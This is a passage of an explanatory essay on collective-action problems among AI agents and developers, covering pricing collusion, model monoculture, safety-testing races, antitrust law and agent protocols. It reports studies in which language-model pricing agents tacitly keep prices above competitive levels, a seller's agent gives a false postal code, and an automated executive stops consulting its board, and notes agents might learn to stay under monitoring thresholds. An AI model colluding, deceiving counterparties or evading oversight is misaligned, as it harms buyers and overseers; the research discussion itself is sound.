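If four sellers agree to act as one, they gain $900 a day and buyers lose $1,950. The $1,050 difference is a net loss, because 30 units that buyers value at more than they cost to supply are never sold.

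The four database users could also gain 900 by agreeing on restraint, without making anyone worse off, because everyone affected by the traffic would take part in the agreement. The sellers' agreement leaves out the buyers, so judging an agreement between agents requires asking who is affected by it without having a say. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have requested an antitrust exemption to slow development together, which raises the same question.

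A seller whose agent avoids competition has no commercial reason to fix the fault, because it raises the seller's profits. Price collusion differs in this way from most of the failures described so far, which harm the deployer at least somewhat.

### How pricing agents can avoid competing

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. In the example, two sellers that share the monopoly profit earn $1,250 a day each. Either can earn $1,406 for one day by selling more, but if its rival competes normally from then on, each earns $1,111 a day. Restraint pays if the market has at least a 53 percent chance of continuing for another day. The threshold is 64 percent with five sellers and 75 percent with ten. A pricing agent that reacts within minutes is almost certain to meet its rivals again, so even ten sellers could keep prices high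 in theory.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing software can learn to collude by itself. They used Q-learning, a method that finds by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Their simulated sellers learned to punish price cuts and then gradually return to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that critics doubted firms would use such software, because it needed long and costly training and competitors could exploit it.

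German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Assad and colleagues studied stations that adopted pricing algorithms and found that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted them. One would expect this pattern if the algorithms weakened competition. If they had only helped each station respond to its customers, a single adopter should have gained too.

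Fish and colleagues then tested language models, which need no special training to set prices. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not communicate, and neither was told that its competitor was a machine. Each received both firms' recent prices and wrote notes to use in its next decision.

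The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on those prices. Prices were too high even when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They were higher when the instructions merely repeated the emphasis on profit, and the firms' combined profit then came close to a monopolist's. If a software vendor sold the same agent to both firms and kept whichever wording earned its customers more, it would choose the more harmful version without intending to fix prices.

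The agents' notes suggest a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these worries affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

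This contrasts with the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, in which no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it. They tested buyers who could message one another, and a model trained to refuse an open conspiracy may still learn that cutting its price is unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which language-model firms selling several products divided the market without communicating.

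### Are laboratory markets too simple?

In a typical pricing experiment, a few nearly identical agents sell one product under stable demand. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ or there are more of them, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model. Patient agents had instructions to pursue long-run profit, while short-sighted ones considered only the present.

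| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
| 1 patient agent and 1 short-sighted agent | 10% |
| 2 agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| 1 patient agent and 1 Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| 2 patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The results for four and five sellers support the common objection that high prices attract new competitors, who then bring prices down. But the result for three sellers shows that one more competitor may not be enough, especially if the newcomer uses the same kind of agent. The number of sellers was also fixed within each run, so high prices could not attract new ones.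 Opening an online shop is much easier than opening a petrol station, so entry will protect some buyers better than others.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects its model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical products in which the cheapest seller makes every sale. Most conventional learning programs compete prices in such markets down almost to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set one price each round after seeing the full record of rivals' prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they saw a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices to use over many rounds. When agents of different designs competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

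An inspector who reads only an agent's instructions could miss the cause of high prices. A firm could choose the more profitable design after ordinary trials without anyone there thinking about collusion.

Evidence from real markets remains limited. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster than other firms did. Reduced competition could explain this, but so could better estimates of what each customer will pay.

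### Enforcement against shared pricing software

Courts have so far dealt mainly with rivals that use the same supplier. On 29 July 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled that guests of Atlantic City casino hotels had made plausible claims against the hotels and Cendyn, a software company, as 何 (2026) reports in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*. The guests allege that the hotels fed private price and occupancy data into a Cendyn program and followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time. They say room prices rose even as occupancy fell. The court accepted that pricing algorithms are not always anticompetitive but reasoned that software can help rivals coordinate without speaking to one another.

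The US Justice Department has a similar case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a court allowed several states to continue their own claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A senior department official has warned companies that saying "the model did it" is not compliance.

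These cases give sellers a reason not to share confidential data through a common program. They do less to deter high prices set by agents that see only each other's prices, like those in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. US law against price fixing generally requires an agreement, and two firms whose agents separately learn to avoid price wars may never have made one, though buyers pay too much either way.

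### Many agents with the same weakness

Keppo and colleagues suggest that diversity among pricing programs may protect competition. Diversity can also protect a group from failing all at once, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) showed how this can waste a shared resource. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two servers. In one test, nine agents remained with one round left. The larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller one two. The agents had just learned that the larger server was working again after a failure. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the larger server in every run, so they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight.

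This loss occurred because all nine agents had the same information and reasoned their way to the same server, not because their interests conflicted. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a two-in-three chance on the crowded one. If each had independently picked the larger server with a probability of 7/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Agents built on two other models spread out more evenly when each was given a different number, with no instruction on how to use it.

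Agents that use the same model can also fail at the same time. Suppose ten delivery companies plan their routes with AI. Model A fails on 1 percent of days and model B on 2 percent, independently of each other. A failure stops every company that uses the model and costs each one $10,000. As long as at least five companies are running, they can carry the others' urgent parcels. If more than five stop, customers lose a further $5 million. The table compares expected daily losses.

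| | All ten use model A | Five use each model |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own losses | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Customers' losses | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $51,000 | $2,500 |

Each company saves $100 a day by choosing model A, so all ten choose it. If customers bear the $5 million loss, no company has a reason to switch. If the companies had to pay it in equal shares, a company switching alone would still gain nothing, since nine failures are as bad as ten. But after four companies had switched, the fifth would spend $100 a day to reduce its expected losses from a mass failure by $4,900 a day. Making companies pay would therefore turn an external cost into a coordination game in which they might still need help to reach the better outcome.

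Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this point in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative available to each firm.

### Would more variety help?

The delivery example assumes that the two models fail independently, which makes variety look more useful than it may be. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven language models to trade in 64 simulated market situations. They measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If these deviations have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across *N* models is

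(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would have removed only about half of the variance. More capable models also deviated in more similar ways. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, but with only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed a difference.

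Similar behaviour helped when the information was good. In simulated markets, replacing random traders with AI agents brought prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI agents did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they follow bad advice. The market had a single asset, and each simulation used only one AI model.

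Ross and colleagues describe a collective-action problem in which each deployer wants the most capable model, even if a more varied market would be safer. Their results also suggest that requiring firms to use different suppliers could help less than intended. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing evidence that models from different companies give identical wrong answers more often than chance.

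How much more often models make the same mistakes than they would by chance depends on what counts as chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that many models miss the same questions simply because those questions are hard. A fair comparison has to account for difficulty, and researchers can reasonably do this in different ways.

Researchers also disagree about the harm to individuals. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If they all use one model, 10 percent of good applicants cannot borrow from any of them, but if their errors are independent, only one in 100,000 is rejected by all five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) treats such repeated rejection as the central danger of shared models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm makes such rejection more likely,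 and they warn against relying on the analogy with single-crop farming. In the example, the effect of sharing a model depends entirely on how independent the lenders' errors would be without it. Lenders that use different models but the same credit records may already make many of the same mistakes.

Software companies face a version of this problem internally. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if one model writes, defends and tests a program, it is likely to miss the weaknesses it introduced. Suppose a model leaves a flaw in 10 percent of programs and a reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, one program in 100 ships with a flaw, but this rises to one in ten if the reviewer shares all the writer's blind spots. A company that bears the losses from its own software failures therefore has good reason to use a different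 reviewer, but much less reason to care whether its competitors use the same one.

Financial supervisors have to care about how the whole group of agents does. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that advances in AI are making financial firms more interconnected through common technologies and providers. The Bank is also working with other countries' authorities to test whether trading agents might "herd", or all move in the same direction, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A supervisor is better placed than any bank to run such tests, because a bank can examine only its own agents.

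## Competitive pressure to deploy before safety work is done

A developer may know that its model needs more testing and release it anyway because a rival is about to launch. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development at all companies together. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development.

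### Why a company may not wait

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, treat the pressure to deploy early as a collective-action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Safety work takes time and money that a developer could spend on reaching the market sooner, and the first company to do so may secure scarce researchers, data and customers who find it hard to switch. A company that cuts its safety work to get ahead leaves its rivals behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs.

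Suppose companies A and B can each test a model for three more months or release it now. Each earns $100 million if they launch at the same time. If only one tests, the other takes $40 million of its sales. Testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. An accident costs the company responsible $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It also costs the other company $100 million, because buyers and regulators become wary of both. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

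| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 97, 97 | 48, 119 |
| **A releases now** | 119, 48 | 70, 70 |

A gains $22 million by skipping the tests, whatever B does, because it wins $40 million in sales and expects to lose an extra $18 million from its own accidents. B faces the same choice, so both release now and each earns $27 million less than if both had tested.

The cost of a rival's accident doesn't affect this decision, because A cannot reduce it by testing its own model, but it does make an agreement more valuable to both companies. Without an agreement, testing would be worthwhile if the gain from being first fell below $18 million, or if a company's own accident cost it more than about $444 million. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies, which also profit from launching early, have avoided a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability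 and customers already make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

Trust between the two developers would not help here, since A does better by skipping the tests even if it is certain that B will do them. That changes if customers can see who tested. Suppose a company that is alone in skipping the tests loses $30 million in sales, so it earns 89 instead of 119. A now prefers to test if B does, but still prefers to skip if B skips. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing pays when

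97*p* + 48(1 − *p*) > 89*p* + 70(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 73 percent.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each changes one part of this inequality. More trust raises *p*. A larger benefit from shared caution raises the 97, and a smaller loss from being the only careful company raises the 48. A smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival lowers the 89, and a worse outcome when nobody is careful lowers the 70. For example, if coming second cost a careful company $20 million in sales instead of $40 million, the 48 would become 68, and A would test if it thought B was more than 20 percent likely to test too.

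### More competitors and better-informed ones

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how the number of competitors and what they know about each other affect the risk of disaster. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose skill minus *s* is highest wins. The winner's AI then has a probability of 1 − *s* of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

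Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a team gains nothing when a rival succeeds safely. If all the teams can see one another's skill, the most skilled team can choose a safety level no higher than its lead in skill over the second team, because at any higher level the second team could win by being less careful. With *n* teams, that lead averages 1/(*n* + 1).

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning from 1/*n* to 1/*n* + δ, but makes a win less likely to be safe. The two effects balance when *s* = 1/*n*.

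| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody's skill is known | Chance of disaster if everybody's skill is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The percentages are high because the teams care only about winning, and a winner that takes no safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If each of two teams values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the chance of disaster falls to zero when they know nothing about either team's skill, and to 42 percent when they can see each other's skill.

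Askell and colleagues want companies to be more transparent about their intentions and actions, because a company that can see its rival's safety work has more reason to trust it. But transparency could also weaken safety, because a company that learns its rival is only slightly ahead also learns that it could overtake by taking slightly less care. Outside inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its next model is.

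### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety delays AGI and lowers the company's chance of being first, but makes a catastrophe less likely. The companies believe being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms them all, including any that stayed out of the race.

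The main result is that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend a larger part of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the number of companies passes a critical threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose four companies are racing. Safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of $400 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect

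0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50,

so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose $120 billion from a possible catastrophe. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of the prize and expects to lose $102.5 billion. It therefore gains $17.5 billion by racing. The possible catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because the company faces it either way, a point that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also makes about the AGI race.

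The cancellation is exact only if adding another racer doesn't change the risk. In the example, a company should drop out if its participation would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 30 percent to more than about 34 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against a racer's own interest, partly because it increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. This objection is strongest when there are two or three leading companies, because with twenty, each could think, perhaps correctly, that its withdrawal would change little.

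Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, more resources can make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But a market with fewer sellers may also have higher prices, which a government would have to weigh against an uncertain reduction in risk.

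The model also gives one reason why companies that spend billions on racing ask for regulation. If one company could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could be better off. When competitors wouldn't believe such a commitment, a law that binds every company can have the same effect. A less flattering explanation is that slowing the race helps whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Companies with either motive would make similar speeches, but one that mainly wants relief from competition should also support rules that burden it as much as they burden its rivals.

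### Deployers under the same pressure

Developers compete to finish models, whereas deployers may compete over every transaction. The easiest precaution for a deployer to cut is often the requirement that an employee approve the agent's actions.

Suppose two dealers' agents buy used kitchen equipment from sellers who accept the first reasonable offer. Each dealer can have an employee check every purchase, which prevents mistakes but takes ten minutes. A good purchase earns $100. Without the check, 5 percent of purchases contain a mistake that costs the dealer $600. The dealers split the purchases equally if they are equally fast, but if only one drops the check, that dealer gets 90 percent of them.

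If both dealers check, each earns an average of $50 per item offered for sale. If only one drops the check, that dealer earns $63 and the other earns $10. If both drop it, each earns $35. Critch's story describes an extreme version of the same problem, in which an automated chief executive stops consulting its board because the meetings slow the company down.

A more reliable model can make it more tempting to skip the check. If the developer cuts the mistake rate to 1 percent, a dealer that is the only one to drop the check earns about $85 instead of $63. The developer's safety work still helps, but deployers cancel some of the benefit when they respond by checking less.

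A marketplace could relieve the pressure on deployers by collecting offers for fifteen minutes before any seller chose one, so that dealers could run the ten-minute check without losing sales. Developers lack this option because no comparable body sets the timetable for releasing new models.

Reid and colleagues found that most public-facing agents had strict limits in mid-2026, which competition had not yet removed. Flash crashes like the one in 2010 are examples of what competitive pressure can lead to, because trading algorithms act much faster than people can.

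### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

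The six-week pause in pretraining looks like evidence against the race models, because a company with close rivals slowed down alone. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

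The figures differ because six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while 2 to 3 days is the delay to capabilities, which depend on many other things. Anthropic continued its research during the six weeks. Suppose a training run takes 90 days, but six more weeks of research cut the computing it needs by a third. The postponed run then takes 60 days and finishes only 12 days late. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls the result of delaying training an "algorithmic overhang".

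Anthropic's existing models can also keep helping with research while a training run is postponed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) identifies the same limitation in a proposal to make companies wait before using each new model for AI research. Their researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse. Even so, in the AI Futures Project's model, such a rule has a larger effect than postponing one training run, because the wait applies to every new model and slows the process by which better AI speeds up research.

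| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

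Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic gave up little technical progress by postponing the training run, so the postponement is a weak test of unilateral restraint. The commercial cost could still be larger, since customers cannot buy an unfinished model. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. However, other news in Amodei's essay may have contributed to the rise.

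A better test is whether rivals slow down in response, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict if Anthropic's commitment were convincing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross. A company gives up much less by calling for joint action in this way than by matching the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

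### Reasons to be careful anyway

A bad accident could bring strict regulation or a loss of trust for the whole industry. This shared risk gives every company a reason to want careful rivals, but in the two-developer example it gave neither developer a reason to test its own model. The risk is therefore a better argument for industry rules than for expecting voluntary caution. US nuclear operators, for example, have an organisation that inspects their plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues suggest that this organisation has worked better than a similar programme in the chemical industry because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

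Customers give developers a more direct incentive to make their products safe, which may have contributed to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. This incentive is weaker for faults that customers cannot see or that harm only people who are not customers.

A company with a clear lead can take more care than one in a close race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But a company that uses a three-month lead for three months of testing no longer has a lead, so it cannot do the same for its next model unless it also works faster than its rivals.

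Amodei believes that a careful company can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. He acknowledges that it works best for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's approach also induces others to race towards superintelligence, which does more harm than good if the safety practices they copy are inadequate.

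Being first may also matter less than companies think. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' work and learn from the market. A few weeks' head start is worth little if customers can easily switch to whichever model is best at the time.

### What competition law lets companies agree on

An agreement to wait would solve the two developers' problem, but it might be illegal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

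Competition law preserves some collective-action problems by design. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies involved but benefits their customers. Rivals therefore cannot defend an agreement just by showing that competition makes them all worse off.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers, courts generally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by their overall effect on competition. Safety alone is not a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

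AI companies face the least legal risk when they share testing methods and warnings about security flaws, fund research together, or develop voluntary standards that any company can use. They can also lobby jointly for regulation, and any company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did. They face the greatest legal risk if they agree on release dates or cap the size of their training runs, because such an agreement resembles a restriction on output. A promise not to release models that fail a shared safety test carries a risk between these two. It is easier to defend if the test addresses a specific danger and the companies do not exchange prices or product plans.

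Regulators have reason to be suspicious even of technical cooperation. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler. The carmakers had legitimately discussed the technical details of equipment that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise use a common safety standard to avoid competing on safety.

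The antitrust exemption AI companies have requested would remove some legal risk but could also make such an agreement easier to reach. A law requiring every developer to wait would not need an exemption, because the companies would not have to make an agreement among themselves.

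## Protocols, marketplaces and bargaining as private solutions

Private solutions are safety measures that the parties arrange without a new law. Rivals can agree on a shared technical standard for how their agents exchange messages, which is one of the easier measures to adopt together because competition law rarely prevents it. Companies that run marketplaces can turn away careless agents, and people harmed by an activity can sometimes pay its owner to stop. Each solution works only if somebody gains enough from it to arrange it.

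### Why firms share a protocol, and why they stall

A *protocol* is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Without a common protocol, 20 companies that want their agents to deal with one another need 190 connections, one for each pair. At $5,000 each, these cost $950,000. With a common protocol, each company builds one connection, and the total falls to $100,000.

The booking companies that had to choose between two message formats both preferred format 1. Real companies often disagree about which protocol to use, because a company that designed one already has software that uses it. Suppose companies A and B have each designed a protocol. The table gives their monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

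| | B uses A's protocol | B uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's protocol** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both companies earn more with a shared protocol than with different ones, so neither gains by leaving one they share. But each would prefer the shared protocol to be its own. Over two years, A earns $48,000 if it adopts B's protocol at once. If A holds out and B gives in after *m* months, A earns *m* + 4(24 − *m*) thousand dollars, which is more than $48,000 if *m* is less than 16. Both companies could therefore hold out for over a year, each expecting the other to give in.

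A company can make rivals more willing to adopt its protocol by handing it to a neutral body, since they no longer have to fear that the company will change the rules to suit itself. In June 2025, Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. IBM later merged a competing protocol into Agent2Agent. Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol to a new fund under the same foundation that December.

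A neutral body does not help if a dominant company prefers to stay incompatible. Suppose A runs the largest marketplace and earns $5,000 a month as long as outside agents cannot connect to it. A will then reject every shared protocol, including its own. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect that platforms will shape competition among agent suppliers by deciding whether to admit rival agents.

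### What the agent protocols settle

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe five protocols that companies and researchers had introduced by October 2025.

| Protocol | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Connects agents to tools and data |
| Agent2Agent | Google | Carries messages between agents |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Carries messages between agents using ordinary web requests |
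| Agent Network Protocol | Researchers, with support from a web-standards community group | Lets agents communicate securely without a central operator |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal | Records a user's permission for an agent to pay |

Agent2Agent lets an agent publish what it can do and which credentials it requires. The organisation that runs the agent still decides what a caller with valid credentials may do.

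The payments protocol uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present at checkout signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. If the bakery owner signs a mandate for a second-hand dough mixer under $2,000 and her agent pays $2,400, the record shows that the agent exceeded its authority. It does not show whether the dealer delivered the mixer or whether the wiring was safe. A scammer's listing can also meet every condition in the mandate.

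Signatures similarly can't show whether an agent's claim is true. In the experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a seller's agent gave a false postal code to the agent holding the buyer's money. A signed message would have proved who sent the code, but not that it was false.

Buyers, sellers and payment companies all lose money when they cannot tell who authorised a purchase, so they have good reason to fix this problem themselves. They have less reason to pay for features that protect people outside the sale, such as a neighbour whose flat burns when a purchased mixer catches fire.

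A long list of supporters is also weak evidence of use. Reid and colleagues found that planned connections between agents were still rare in mid-2026. Wider use would bring its own risks. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that if standards make it almost free to connect agents, the network could grow faster than the systems that keep it safe.

### Proving who an agent is

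A marketplace cannot keep out a seller it has removed if the seller can return under another name. Suppose a new identity costs $1 and a dishonest agent makes $50 before the marketplace removes it. The agent's owner gains $49 with each new identity.

An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier that works across many platforms, along with signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could issue a credential stating that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales. A buyer's agent elsewhere could check the signature and would accept the record if it trusted the marketplace. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that a market should admit an agent only after tying the agent's identifier to its owner's verified legal identity.

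A scheme that gives something to each person, such as an equal vote or allowance, has to stop one person from posing as many. Proof-of-personhood systems do this by checking a person's links to other verified people, or by scanning an iris. Such systems need widespread adoption (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The alternative is a closed platform where users must log in, but a logged-in user can still run many agents.

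Portable records would help honest sellers and their customers, but a marketplace may not want to issue them. A seller with ten years of good reviews will hesitate to leave a marketplace if they cannot take the reviews along, and the marketplace can then charge that seller more. The proposal therefore needs open standards that the largest marketplaces accept.

### What a marketplace gains by excluding careless agents

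A marketplace that takes a share of every sale loses money when its members stop trusting one another, so it has a reason to protect them that no single member has.

Suppose a marketplace loses $1 in fees for every $8 its members lose to careless agents, because those losses lead members to trade less. Three sellers' agents each cause $8,000 of harm a year and create only $4,000 of benefits for everyone involved, so it would be best to exclude all three.

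| Agent | Fees it pays | Who suffers the harm | Other fees the marketplace loses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 | Other members | $1,000 | Excludes it |
| Second | $2,000 | Other members | $1,000 | Keeps it |
| Third | $500 | Outsiders | $0 | Keeps it |

The second agent harms members but is too profitable for the marketplace to exclude. The third harms only people who pay the marketplace nothing, so the marketplace has no commercial reason to act unless those people can sue it or damage its reputation.

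*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes much more extensive rules. It warns that a network of specialised agents might together match people at nearly every mental task before any single AI system does, without anyone noticing. It recommends four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Under the market rules, agents would pay for the harm they cause other users, leave deposits before taking on risky tasks, and be paused automatically if activity became dangerously fast. It also recommends keeping some intervention thresholds secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them.

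Such pauses partly insulate a market from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that no single party controls how insulated the whole agent economy is. One marketplace can stop trading during a crash, but traders may move to others that stay open, which leaves the marketplaces with a collective-action problem of their own.

### Charges and deposits

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a shared database that becomes less useful when agents fill it with repetitive text. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95 percent redundant and a low fee to add something new.

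Such a charge would reduce the number of queries from the four companies that slowed down a database. Each query was worth 100 − *Q* cents, where *Q* was the total number of queries per minute. With a charge of *t* cents per query, each of the four agents would send (100 − *t*)/5 queries a minute.

| Charge per query | Total queries | Joint value before charges | Operator's revenue | Each company keeps |
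|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 | 400 |
| 37.5 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,875 | 156 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 100 |

*Queries are per minute and amounts are in cents per minute.*

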